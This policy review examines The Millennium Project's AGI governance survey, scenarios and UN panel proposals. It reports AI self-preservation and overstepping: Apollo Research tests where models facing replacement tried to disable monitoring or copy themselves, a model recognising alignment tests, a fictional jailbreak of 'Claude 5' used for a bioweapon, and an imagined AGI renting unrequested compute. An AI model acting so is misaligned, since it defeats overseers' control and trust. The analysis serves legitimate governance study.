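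Many of the rules also combined several ideas, which AAPOR advises against. For example, a person who wanted to limit a repeat offender's chips but not its electricity could not express that with one number. Another rule combined self-improvement and self-replication, and a participant suggested separating them.

### From ratings to recommendations

The report opens with an executive summary of recommendations for developers, governments, the UN and users. The ratings had almost no effect on which rules the summary includes. It covers, in some form, 19 of the 22 rules that at least half of the raters scored 9 or 10, and 17 of the 19 rules below that level, a slightly higher proportion.

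The Project does not print the survey scores beside its recommendations. It advises developers to give AGI a compassionate capability and connect it to governments for continuous auditing, though only 29 per cent of respondents gave either idea a top score. Its list for the UN begins with lessons from weapons treaties, the lowest-rated of all the rules. Three of the high-scoring shutdown rules, including the one at 75 per cent, have no recommendation of their own, but the Project does recommend that an AGI pause itself after unexpected behaviour and not control its own power switch.

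The Project can reasonably reply that low-rated ideas may still be useful, and it describes the list as potential rules that "should be considered". A new agency would be foolish to ignore what inspectors learned from chemical weapons, even if few people rated that lesson a 9 or 10. But including low-rated ideas means that the recommendations come more from the research team's judgement than from the panel's ratings, and the summary should make that clear.

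In the same summary, The Millennium Project claims that most of the panel agreed AGI governance must be both global and national, with businesses, academics and NGOs taking part throughout. No question tested that statement directly. The closest evidence is the rating for the TransInstitution, which had a majority of one. The summary then says "some preferred a decentralized system", although that model received nearly as many high ratings as the UN-led one.

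The summary also claims that "most recognized the common existential threat of unregulated AGI" and concluded that some global governance was necessary. The Project did not ask how likely an existential catastrophe was. Fifty-nine per cent gave a top score to monitoring for ASI, but people can want a warning system for a danger they consider unlikely. The comments include fears of extinction and arguments for private competition, and the Project doesn't report how many people expressed each.

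### What the survey contributed

The survey's best contribution may be its comments, which raised problems that the ratings could not show. Several participants warned that an off-switch could cause harm. Once a hospital or power grid relies on an AGI, a mistaken shutdown could kill people, and an attacker could trigger one on purpose. One participant suggested making it possible to switch off individual modules instead of the whole system. That would help if the fault was confined to one module, but engineers would still need a full shutdown when they didn't know where the fault was.

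Another participant objected that "safety" was too vague to certify. They suggested starting with a few clearly unacceptable acts, such as self-replication or advising terrorists on bioweapons, and requiring formal proofs that a system would not commit them. This is more specific than asking for alignment with the principles of half a dozen organisations, but producing such proofs is a hard technical problem, and others on the panel doubted that anyone could prove how an AGI would behave.

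One objection to the plan to audit training material was that datasets may be too large to audit practically, since they may contain trillions of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Companies would also be reluctant to reveal their datasets. Some participants compared usage logs to the flight recorders that help investigators explain plane crashes, while others saw them as a threat to privacy. A workable rule would have to specify who can read the logs and when, but the Project's one-line proposal did not.

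Some of these comments influenced the recommendations, although the scores had little visible effect. After participants noted that persuasion can promote healthy habits, the Project added an exception to its ban on psychological manipulation for programmes that people agree to, such as those for weight loss. It also separated human supervision of self-replication from guidelines for self-improvement, and reworded the proposal for UN software inside every AGI as something to "consider".

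The Project was also open about disagreement, publishing comments that called the UN untrustworthy, the proposed rules unenforceable and some of the Project's assumptions unwarranted. It published the raw votes on the governance models and the names of most participants, so others can check some of its claims, including those the figures don't support.

The panel had a wider geographical range than in the first phase. The survey list includes more than 40 people from Latin America, as well as participants from South Korea, Iran, Kenya, Cameroon and Libya. The results cannot represent opinion in any of those countries, but they include views that a panel drawn only from the leading AI powers would have missed. The survey also gave governments an early list of possible rules specifically for AGI, when most official work concerned existing systems.

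Participants proposed further options in response to the final, open question. One suggested regulating AGI like medicines, with producers testing their products and reporting the results, and regulators able to withdraw a licence if harm appears later. Elsewhere, a participant argued that compulsory registration would drive projects underground and suggested giving developers who agreed to monitoring early access to advanced chips. That incentive would appeal most to developers without such chips, and much less to a large company or a military that already had them.

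Military development was the largest gap in the list of rules. All six questions about rules covered only non-military AGI. One participant asked how a civilian agency could stop military agencies from spreading AGI. Another expected AGI to emerge first from unregulated military research, in which case a licensing system limited to civilian AGI would not cover the first AGI.

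## Five scenarios for AGI governance to 2035

The third phase of the Project's AGI study consists of five scenarios, each an imagined history of AGI governance up to 2035. The Millennium Project (2026) released them on 15 August 2026 in *Future AI–AGI: Issues, Governance, Scenarios*, a 169-page report that also contains the opinions and survey results from the first two phases. Glenn, the lead author, said in the release that if people get the "initial conditions" of AGI wrong, there may be no second chance. His 2025 book on the study had one scenario, about a 2050 economy in which AGI leaves people free to pursue their own interests. The 2026 scenarios cover the earlier years, when governments and companies would have to set those conditions.

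### How the Project wrote and reviewed them

An early outline of the study called for scenarios based on the results of the Delphi survey. The survey panel would then judge whether the governance model in each scenario was feasible, viable and effective.

In practice the order was looser. The Millennium Project (2024) announced in July of that year that it had first drafts of all five scenarios, ranging "from failure to success", while it was still preparing its report on the survey. The scenario writers may already have known the results, since Glenn had helped run the survey. The Millennium Project's web page on the study describes the scenarios as in peer review but doesn't name the reviewers or explain what they checked, so it is unclear whether the Delphi panel ever judged the five models.

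Four of the five authors held posts in the Project when the work began. Glenn runs it, Mariana Todorova chaired the Bulgarian Node, David Wood co-chaired the UK Node, and José Cordeiro chaired the Venezuelan Node and led RIBER, the network for Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries. The fifth was Ben Goertzel of SingularityNET, one of the main contributors to the first phase.

The authors also knew each other's work well. Todorova's *Annual Activities Millennium Project Bulgarian Node* (2023) lists interviews with some of the 55 leading figures, and she later sat on the UN expert panel that Glenn chaired. Cordeiro and Wood had written a book together on ending ageing. *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI*, Wood's (2025) review of Glenn's book, calls the book "groundbreaking" and Glenn a friend and colleague. Five people this close to the Project are less likely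 than outsiders to question its assumptions, though that does not make the scenarios wrong.

### The five outcomes

Ibon Zugasti, the Project's deputy director, presented the scenarios to a Russian foresight conference in October 2026. Di Berardo (2026) sums up the idea behind each in a phrase in *Insights on AGI at the XVI HSE International Academic Conference*. The last column below adds the closest governance model from the 2023 survey and the share of raters who expected it to be highly effective.

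| Scenario | Main idea | Closest model in the 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity Gets Lucky | Proactive international cooperation | None |
| ASI Awakens | Decentralised models | Decentralised AGI that nobody owns (45%) |
| Robotto-san Becomes Prime Minister | Institutions evolve and integrate rights | None |
| UN AGI Governance | UN-led system with several levels | UN AGI agency with other bodies (46%) |
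| Too Little, Too Late | Institutions fail | None |

No scenario is mainly about the TransInstitution, which the panel rated highest in the survey, or the internationally supervised computing centres. Both may play a part in the stories, but a scenario about the TransInstitution would have better shown how it could succeed or collapse.

### Too Little, Too Late

Wood almost certainly wrote an early version of the failure scenario. Seven weeks before the Project announced its drafts, he published *Dateline* (Wood, 2024) on his blog, a story about failed AI governance that ends on 1 January 2036. Its first part is titled "Too little, too late". The post doesn't mention the Project, and the Project's published scenario may differ from it after two years of revision.

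The narrator is an isolated AI whose power is running out. No humans are left. Wood calls the story "self-unfulfilling" because he hopes readers will prevent what it describes.

He starts with real events that he considers ignored warnings. One is WannaCry, a North Korean computer worm that in 2017 infected as many as 300,000 machines and behaved in ways its makers had not expected. In two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max, which killed 346 people, pilots could not regain control from faulty software that the company had hurried into service. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released poison gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and had also collected anthrax and Ebola, but lacked the skill to use them. Wood puts the danger as a formula:

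adverse motivation + technology + knowledge + vulnerability = catastrophe

His argument would work better if he multiplied the factors instead of adding them. Aum had plenty of motivation, but its attack killed 13 people rather than thousands because one of the other factors was close to zero. AI could raise that factor for the next such group.

The invented events begin in spring 2025 with a UN assembly called "AI: the people decide". Delegates talk about bias, jobs and justice, and hardly discuss the next generation of models. "Accelerationists", who want superintelligence as soon as possible, encourage this focus because it distracts regulators. In 2028 an anti-technology group gets past the safeguards of an AI called Claude 5 and uses its advice to make a virus that kills nearly a billion people. Officials revive an unused second version of the EU's AI Act and then drop it again.

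A year later a religious cult with its own AI nearly starts a nuclear war. Another country's AI breaks into the cult's system and stops it, but most governments dismiss the news because they don't trust the hackers who reported it.

By this time a coalition of safety advocates has persuaded politicians to sign pledges that AI will never have complete control of dangerous weapons, that an independent body will audit advanced systems before release, and that work on remote off-switches will continue. The politicians rarely enforce these pledges. Secretive developers with far more money remain outside the coalition, and the near miss only makes the accelerationists among them work faster.

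In the early 2030s the climate deteriorates sharply. Some countries use AI to alter it, which relieves some regions and brings drought and floods to others. Someone releases a virus aimed at the leaders responsible, and the leaders' side retaliates with malware. Nuclear weapons turn out to depend on faulty AI systems, and the weapons launch. The narrator calls this last part a reconstruction of what may have happened.

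Two of the coalition's pledges are close to the licensing and shutdown rules in the Project's survey. They fail because the most dangerous developers never signed and nobody punishes violations. A secret project wins the race to superintelligence, but the final disaster in Wood's scenario comes through nuclear weapons. A licensing system limited to non-military AGI, like the one in the survey, could therefore work perfectly and still not prevent it.

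Wood also disagrees with the Project on a basic point, the strict separation of narrow from general AI. He counts it among the mistakes that doom humanity, because it splits safety work between groups that stop talking to each other. In his view, even a narrow system can form unexpected subgoals or cause a catastrophe if it runs something important enough. The Project makes this separation throughout its AGI work, and one of the governance models in its survey was a UN agency with a division for each kind of AI. The Project deserves credit for choosing an author who disagreed with it about this.

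The least convincing part of Wood's scenario is the aftermath of the virus. The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 killed roughly 15 million people in its first two years, and in 2025 the organization's member states adopted a pandemic agreement, though it was slow and imperfect. In Wood's scenario, a far deadlier pandemic with a known AI origin produces no lasting law at all. He attributes this to years of weakened media, universities and elections, so every other safeguard in the story depends on healthy institutions.

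To address these failures, he proposes agreeing in advance on "canary signals", warning signs that would oblige governments to act, so that nobody can redefine the danger after it appears. He also wants more work on auditing and control relative to raw capability, and designs that leave out dangerous features such as fully general reasoning. He expects governance to grow step by step from simple beginnings, not from "a single grand negotiation". This view is compatible with a modest first treaty, but not with waiting for a complete one.

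### Cooperation, decentralisation, rights and the UN

*Humanity Gets Lucky* concerns cooperation that begins before a crisis forces it. The title is an odd match for the word "proactive", unless the point is that good planning would not be enough. Countries could agree on sensible rules and still depend on the first AGI arriving late, or on its early failures being small. Governments can influence when AGI arrives by slowing development, but they can't ensure that its early failures are small.

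Goertzel has promoted the decentralised model in *ASI Awakens* for years through SingularityNET. He expects human-level AI within three to five years, according to TechRadar's *Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad*. He has long rejected the view that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. The reading list in Shapira's *Dr. Ben Goertzel vs. Liron Shapira* includes his 2010 essay against that "scary idea".

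Decentralisation prevents one company or state from owning AGI, but it also leaves nobody clearly responsible when something goes wrong. This matters more if the network produces an ASI, which no regulator could correct. The outcome would then depend on the values that thousands of developers had already built into the system, perhaps without agreeing on them, and on whether those values last.

*Robotto-san Becomes Prime Minister* ("Robotto-san" means roughly "Mr Robot" in Japanese) considers whether future AGIs should have rights, a question from the first phase. The idea of an AI running a government is less remote than it was when the study began. In 2024 a candidate for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promised to let a chatbot make the decisions, and Albania has since given an AI system the title of minister. According to The Spectator Australia, a political figure in Japan named Matsuda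 told a podcast that rule by algorithm would be inevitable once the over-seventies had died.

Rights for AGI would conflict with the most popular rule in the Project's survey, that an AGI must never be able to disable a human-controlled off-switch. An AI with a legal right to continue existing could go to court to avoid being switched off, and one that held office could influence the officials who control the switch. A constitution could let parliament dismiss an AI from office without deleting it, but parliament would need a way to judge the AI's performance without relying on the AI's own account.

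*UN AGI Governance* covers the Project's preferred policy. In the same talk, Zugasti urged policymakers to consider a UN framework convention, global safety certification and a UN AGI Agency. Glenn had described the choice more starkly in an essay for Imagining the Digital Future's *Essays Part II*. He expects a "self-actualization economy" if national licensing and global governance work before anyone releases AGI on the internet. The alternative in his title is a superintelligence beyond human control.

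Such a system can succeed only if national regulators find the developers in their own countries, the UN agency can tell a strict regulator from a lenient one, and the leading AI powers accept the agency's judgement about their own companies. The last condition is the hardest to meet. If one of these powers stays out, the other has a reason to leave, and the agency could end up certifying only countries that have no AGI to license.

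### How the early assumptions look in 2026

A few of Wood's dates have passed, though he didn't intend them as forecasts. No UN assembly resembling "AI: the people decide" took place in 2025. That year the Council of Presidents convened its panel specifically on AGI, so at least one group close to the UN was discussing the subject that Wood's delegates avoided.

Wood's story includes a Claude 5. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a safety report on the real Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, two years before the story's attack. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This assessment supports Wood's general concern about knowledge more than his plot, in which a splinter group of hackers designs a virus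 that kills only people who wear smartwatches.

The EU revised its AI Act in 2026, as he had imagined. But the revision mainly gave companies more time by postponing the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

The United States and China have moved toward direct talks on AI, a development that none of the five summaries mentions. *Navigating the AGI transition and the rise of the Synthetic Society* (Di Berardo, 2026) reports a July interview in which Glenn described progress toward a UN-brokered agreement and "quiet moves" toward a deal between the two countries. Axios and Reuters reported that in September the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. Such a channel might have helped in Wood's scenario, where governments in 2029 ignore a true warning because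 it came from a rival. It would now be useful to add a scenario in which the two powers regulate AGI between themselves and the other 191 UN members have to accept the result.

Glenn also said in the interview that there were already signs of emerging superintelligence. If he is right, the UN-led scenario is seriously short of time. The Project estimates that setting up international rules would take ten years. Counted from 2024, that means about 2034, a year before the scenarios end. A scenario in which governance has succeeded by 2035 therefore has to explain who kept AGI under control while diplomats were still working on the rules.

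### What a scenario can and cannot show

Writing a scenario is a good way to find out what a proposed rule depends on. A list can present "independent audits" and "remote shutdown" as separate rules, but Wood had to decide who would carry them out, who would refuse and what would happen next. He found that both rules depended on including developers who had strong reasons to hide.

It can't show how likely any of this is. A detailed story often seems more believable than a vague one, though each added event makes the whole less probable. Suppose that Wood's plot has ten essential steps and that each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the complete chain is:

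0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

That is 11 per cent, even though each step was likely on its own. This is not the probability of human extinction, which could come about in other ways. The same arithmetic applies to the hopeful scenarios, which may depend on a long series of agreements and inspections all going well.

One outright failure among five scenarios also does not mean that the risk is 20 per cent. A UN-led scenario that ends well is not evidence that a UN agency would work, because the scenario's author decides whether the inspectors find the secret laboratory.

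At least three of the five authors came to the scenarios with existing commitments. Before the third phase began, Wood (2024) had written four scenarios of the transition to AGI in *Cautionary tales and a ray of hope*, and hoped that all but one would be "self-blocking prophecies". Goertzel had a network to promote, and Glenn had called for a UN agency. The scenarios are best read as careful statements of what each author believed could happen, and five authors with other commitments might have produced a very different range.

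The Project's five scenarios are also hard to compare with each other because they differ in so many ways at once. Someone who prefers the UN-led outcome to *ASI Awakens*, for example, cannot easily tell how much of the difference is due to the UN. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, is more systematic. It builds five scenarios, each with two endings, on two variables: whether automated research makes AI progress fast or gradual, and whether one actor or many control it. A reader can hold the speed of progress constant and see what changes when control becomes more concentrated.

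### The contrast with AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and his team at the AI Futures Project, is a different kind of scenario. It describes the team's best guess at what would happen, based on trend extrapolations, wargames and expert feedback. They also published forecasts of computing power and timelines, and put the first AI that could outperform the best human programmers in March 2027. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the leading company keeps racing and its AI kills humanity, while in the other the company slows down and people keep control.

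Specific dates and numbers make it easier to see what a forecast got wrong or right. In 2025, the pseudonymous critic titotal examined *AI 2027*'s timeline model and found that one version gave early dates almost regardless of how capable AI was assumed to be at the start. *Too Little, Too Late* has no model that critics could examine in this way. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits *AI 2027* with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, co-authored *AI 2027*, but others can check the recorded prediction.

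The Project's scenarios are broader than *AI 2027*, in which a few people at one company and in the US government make most of the important decisions and international institutions hardly matter. That may be realistic for a crisis that lasts only months, but it offers little to a diplomat from Kenya or Brazil. The Project's scenarios cover the UN, open networks and even constitutional changes, and they allow a decade for such institutions to develop. If AGI takes until the 2030s, the questions they raise will be more useful than a month-by-month account of 2027.

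Even Kokotajlo's team has since written a scenario closer to the Project's. Its earlier forecast of disaster did not set out what governments should do instead. In July 2026 the team published *Plan A*, which Astral Codex Ten describes as a wish list and a positive vision rather than another prediction.

The Centre for Future Generations recommends that governments pair scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections. The Millennium Project could use its existing Real-Time Delphi for this. For example, it could ask a panel how likely it is that both the United States and China will admit foreign AI inspectors by 2030, then compare the answers with what happened. The Project may soon have another chance to do so. Its *AGI Impacts on Social Coherence by 2035* outlines a new study that would build on the governance scenarios and look at how AGI could hold societies together or pull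 them apart.

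## The proposed UN convention and AGI agency

The Project's UN-led scenario depends on institutions that don't exist yet. *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, a short report that Glenn and eight other experts wrote for the Council of Presidents in 2025, makes the best-known case for creating them. It recommends four steps at the UN but barely describes how anyone would license or inspect an AGI. The Project's own studies and Glenn's book on them cover this in more detail.

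### The panel and its standing

At a meeting in Seoul in 2024, the former Assembly presidents on the Council called for a panel on AGI because they thought earlier international work had dealt mostly with narrower AI. They asked Glenn to form and chair it.

The panel had strong technical expertise. Yoshua Bengio has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Stuart Russell co-wrote the leading AI textbook. Joon Ho Kwak advises South Korea's AI Safety Institute, and Lan Xue chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. José Jaime Villalobos leads work on multilateral governance at the Future of Life Institute, which Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped set up. Renan Araujo manages research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank. Mariana Todorova, one of the Project's scenario writers, is a former member of Bulgaria's parliament.

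According to The Millennium Project, all nine panel members served in their personal capacities, so Lan's participation does not commit China to anything. The panel was not a cross-section of opinion. Two members came from the Project and two from the institute that had helped pay for its first phase. None came from Africa, South Asia or a leading AI company, and none was a prominent sceptic such as Yann LeCun.

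The Council had also partly decided the panel's conclusions in advance. The terms of reference are in an appendix to the report's Portuguese edition, The Millennium Project's *Governança da Transição para a Inteligência Artificial Geral*. They required the panel to stress urgency and help mobilise the General Assembly, and they already described a special session on AGI as the fastest, most effective and cheapest way to start a global debate. A panel with these instructions could hardly conclude that the Assembly should wait or that another body should lead. The Council also wanted proposals for the private sector, but all four of the panel's recommendations are for the UN.

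The panel presented a first version in Bratislava in April 2025. The final version then went formally to the President of the General Assembly, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). Neither step made the recommendations UN policy. The Council can't pass resolutions or call a special session. Under the UN Charter, a special session requires a request from the Security Council or a majority of member states. A General Assembly resolution would only recommend action to governments, and a convention would bind only the states that ratified it. Some journalists missed the distinction, as in NDTV's headline *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action*, which attributes the warning to the UN itself.

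### The case for acting before AGI exists

All nine members believed that developers could build AGI this decade. They pointed to the speed of recent progress, the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies were committing, and the growing use of AI in AI research itself. In *Future of AGI*, his slides for a June 2025 talk, Glenn put the investment at about ten times that of the Manhattan Project. This spending shows how much companies want AGI, but they could spend that much without being close to building it.

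The strength of the forecast also depends on the language. AGI "might well" arrive within the decade according to the English extracts in *Governance of the transition to AGI* on David Wood's blog, dw2 (2025), but probably will according to the Portuguese edition.

The argument holds even without a firm date for AGI, however. Companies and countries are racing to build AGI first, so they put speed ahead of safety. Some of the harm could be irreversible, and national and international rules take years to set up. If governments wait until they are sure AGI is close, they will have no rules when it arrives. If they start early, diplomats may write rules for a technology that turns out quite different from what they expected, which is one reason the panel wanted flexible rules.

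The panel lists six dangers. Humans could irreversibly lose control of AGI. AGI could help states or terrorists build weapons of mass destruction. It could attack power grids, banks and hospitals. It could concentrate wealth and power in a few countries or companies. It could threaten humanity's survival, either through human misuse or by pursuing its own goals. Humanity could also lose the benefits of well-managed AGI, which in the panel's view might include a cure for cancer, an end to poverty and help with climate change.

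These dangers need different remedies. An off-switch helps if an AGI stops obeying its owners, but not if a government uses an obedient AGI to stay in power forever. Licensing could make the second problem worse if only a few companies can afford to qualify.

The panel cited tests by Apollo Research, a London group that studies deception by AI systems, as evidence that AI might resist control. Apollo gave models a goal and let them discover that their developers planned to stop or replace them. Some then tried to disable monitoring or copy themselves elsewhere. The situations were staged, so the tests did not measure how often the models would do this in ordinary use.

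Glenn often cites a survey in which half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction through failure to control AI, as he does in the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). This statistic is weaker than it sounds. It seems to come from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which put the question to only some of its respondents and counted permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

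### The four recommendations

The panel wanted the General Assembly to hold a session specifically on AGI and consider four proposals there.

| Proposal | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Global AGI Observatory | To "track progress in AGI-relevant research and development" and give member states early warnings |
| International system of best practices and certification | To "provide certification for AGI security, development, and usage" |
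| UN Framework Convention on AGI | To set "shared objectives and flexible protocols to manage AGI risks" and share the benefits fairly |
| Feasibility study on a UN AGI Agency | To examine whether the UN should have such an agency, "ideally in an expedited process" |

The observatory would draw on the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which has 40 members from 37 countries and which Bengio co-chairs. The panel may not help much with AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, his slides for the Council of Presidents, Glenn (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that the panel has no working group on AGI and that its members worry much more about current harms, inequality and human rights. Some members, both academics and people with industry ties, resist discussing loss of control. *The UN's New AI Panel*, in Fair Observer, calls on the Secretary-General to make AGI the panel's main subject. That would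 be cheaper than founding an observatory but would mean overruling many of the panel's members.

If a new observatory relied on published research, it would learn about a dangerous system at the same time as everyone else. To give early warnings, it would need companies' unpublished test results, and the panel doesn't explain how the observatory would get them.

The certification system would verify that an AGI is aligned with human values, stays under control, does not deceive people and comes from a secure developer. The panel does not specify who would issue the certificates or what tests an AGI would have to pass.

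A framework convention is a treaty in which states first agree on general aims and procedures and then add detailed protocols. The usual example of success is the Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer, which had no binding limits on ozone-destroying chemicals. States added them two years later in the Montreal Protocol. For AGI, the panel wanted tiers of risk, with standards or licences for some systems and joint international research facilities for the more dangerous ones. It also wanted red lines and tripwires. A tripwire is an ability, such as a system's ability to copy itself to other computers, that states agree in advance will oblige them to act once tests detect it.

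The fourth proposal is more cautious than the Project's own position. Glenn had called for a UN agency since 2023, but the panel recommended only a feasibility study. The panel's conclusion nevertheless includes "a dedicated AGI agency" in the overall approach. The UN's official advisory body on AI had also been cautious. Its report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) discussed an international AI agency but left the idea to be considered later if the risks became more serious.

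### One company's path through the licensing system

The Project's studies describe a more complete system than the panel did. In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a paper for the UN, Glenn argues that even if countries agreed on the right initial conditions for AGI, they would still need a global system to enforce them. Under the Project's proposal, developers would prove that their AGI was safe, national bodies would issue licences, a UN agency would certify the national procedures, and audits would continue for as long as the AGI was in use.

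Suppose Tamarack, an invented Canadian company, has built an AGI that can run a hospital's supplies, rotas and repairs. Before selling it, Tamarack applies to a Canadian licensing body. The company has to show that people can shut the AGI down and that the AGI can't disable the off switch. It also opens its training material to auditors, vets its staff and shows that the AGI follows principles from bodies such as UNESCO and the OECD.

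The licensing body also tests the AGI in simulated emergencies. In a briefing sheet on AGI, The Millennium Project (2024) suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology prepare such simulations for the United States. The UN agency has reviewed and certified Canada's procedure, which gives other countries some reason to trust the licence.

Under the proposal, a hospital in Nairobi that bought an AGI system would have to keep a log, like a flight recorder's, from which investigators could reconstruct any decision. According to Glenn, users would also accept a "safety pause link" to their national authority, which would in turn be linked to the UN agency.

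Six months later, the AGI starts renting computing power that nobody asked for. Built-in audit software detects this and pauses the AGI, so the staff have to order supplies by hand. According to the log, the extra capacity was for forecasting a blood shortage. The Canadian regulator can demand a correction or withdraw the licence. If Tamarack ignored the regulator and kept selling the system, it could become a serious repeat offender, and the government and the UN agency could block its chips and electricity.

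In the example, the AGI is in Kenya and its developer is in Canada, but the Project does not settle which regulator has final authority. Its wording also varies on what the UN agency would certify. Most of the rules refer to national licensing procedures, but one refers to "UN certification of a national license". Certifying procedures would require the agency to review up to 193 national systems. If it certified individual licenses instead, it would have to review every licensed AGI in the world, which would take far more staff and much deeper access to companies' code.

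The timing of the licence matters even more, because Tamarack can't test an AGI before building it, so the proof of safety comes after the training. A system able to improve itself or escape could do so in the laboratory, before anyone applies for a licence. Glenn wants national licensing to cover both development and use, which suggests one licence to train an AGI and a second to release it. Regulators would then have to judge the first application from plans, computing power and earlier models.

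Glenn's 2025 book, *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, collects the rules and governance models and describes them for politicians. It has only about three pages on how the UN agency would be structured and managed. The survey's rule that AGI experts and ethicists should help manage the agency does not specify who would appoint them, how states would vote or who would pay.

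### What other international systems have managed

Governments already inspect dangerous technology across borders. The closest models are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues, including Villalobos, adapted the aviation model to AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI*.

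| System | Who checks what | What happens to violators |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | International inspectors check nuclear material and sites | The agency's board can report a state to the Security Council |
| Civil aviation | National authorities certify aircraft, airlines and pilots, and ICAO audits the authorities | Other countries can restrict the state's airlines |
| Trager and colleagues | An international body certifies each country's AI regulation | Other countries refuse its AI-related goods and stop selling it AI chips |
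| The Project | National bodies license AGI, and a UN agency certifies their procedures | The developer loses its licence and, for serious repeat offences, its chips and power |

Aviation is the better match for the Project's design. One participant in the 2023 survey recommended it as a model because each country keeps its own rules, inspections and penalties while the UN coordinates them. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, can't ground a plane or fine an airline, so other countries do the enforcing. For example, if the US regulator finds that a country's oversight falls below ICAO standards, it can stop that country's airlines from opening new routes to the United States.

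This works because airlines need to land abroad, but a company with an AGI could sell its services online from an uncertified country, or use the system privately to trade shares or design weapons. Trager and colleagues tried to create a similar incentive through trade, so that a country without proper AI rules would lose customers and chips. The Project has a penalty for Tamarack if it breaks the rules, but no comparable penalty for Canada if it issues licences too easily. Adding the trade penalty would fix this if the countries with the largest markets and the best chips took part.

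The Boeing 737 Max crashes show how certification can fail even in a mature industry. Most countries had relied on the American certificate, and the American regulator had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing. A UN agency that reviewed only procedures could easily miss the same problem in AI, where companies know far more than their regulators.

The IAEA has stronger powers, but it also has something physical to inspect. It treats eight kilograms of plutonium, which inspectors can weigh, as roughly enough for a bomb. The nearest equivalent for AI is computing power, since the largest training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, so any limit would need regular revision. Inspectors also have to find the right buildings. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear programme alongside the sites the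 IAEA was inspecting, and many states accepted wider inspections as a result. The panel was right to say that AGI would be harder to manage than nuclear energy.

Newer proposals differ mainly in how many countries they need and how much AI development they would allow. The panel cited a 2024 paper in which Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada proposed a framework convention on global AI challenges. Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill suggested in 2025 that countries could copy Intelsat, the satellite organisation in which the United States at first held most of the votes because it paid most of the costs. Such an organisation would be less equal than a UN agency but easier for a leading power to accept.

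Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went much further in November 2025, with a draft agreement under which the United States, China and other countries would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to prevent superintelligence. In his May 2026 slides, Glenn lists a draft UN treaty on AI and AGI as work by the Future of Life Institute under Villalobos.

### Proof of safety and military AGI

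No one has an accepted way to prove that an AGI is safe. Testing alone can't do it. If a system passes a number of independent tests without a single failure, a standard rule gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence:

failure rate ≈ 3 / number of tests

After 10,000 perfect tests, the failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, an AGI that made a million decisions a day could fail 300 times daily. Even this assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. One of the panel's footnotes cites Apollo's finding that the AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet often recognised when it was being tested for alignment. That finding supports the panel's warning about deception but also undermines the certificates the panel wanted.

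Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, reports that the UN's scientific panel found that safeguards still could not keep pace with AI's capabilities as of 2026.

A supporter of licensing can answer that developers who can't prove safety shouldn't get a licence. That is consistent and close to Russell's view, but it would make the licensing system a ban until developers could prove safety, and governments should know this before they sign. The alternative is to require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low, as regulators already do for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. This would let licensing begin, but it relies on judgement rather than proof, and someone would have to decide how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable.

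The Project's survey covered only non-military AGI. The wording of the panel's proposed convention has no such limit. The panel warned specifically about swarms of AGI-controlled weapons but did not explain how inspectors would enter a military laboratory. If military AGI stayed exempt, Tamarack could lose its civilian licence and still sell the same system to an army.

Other systems have similar exemptions. The Chicago Convention on civil aviation does not apply to military aircraft, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons. The major powers would probably not have joined either treaty without these exemptions. But an AGI that escaped from a military network could endanger the rest of the world, which a military plane crash rarely does.

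One survey participant wanted a separate programme for military AI under the Security Council. *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (Glenn, 2025) also lists a joint panel on AGI and the military with the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments. Parliaments approve military budgets, so they could demand off-switches and tests from their own armed forces. But they can't check another country's armed forces, and a government that suspects its rival of cheating is unlikely to slow down.

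### Enforcement and the great powers

Several survey participants doubted that the UN could enforce anything. They pointed to land mines, nuclear proliferation and greenhouse gases, and one noted that inspectors can at least see most weapons. The record on nuclear proliferation is better than this suggests. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors deserve part of the credit, along with alliances and American pressure. Whether a partial success would be good enough for AGI depends on how much damage a single violator could do.

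The UN's power to compel states lies with the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto. One participant proposed that no country should have a veto in the AGI agency and that every rule should expire after a set time. Majority voting would stop one state from blocking a rule, but an outvoted state could leave. Another participant made the more practical suggestion that national agencies have access to the code and report to the UN agency, since some countries would never let foreign officials read it. The UN agency would then depend on honest reporting by the governments it was supposed to check.

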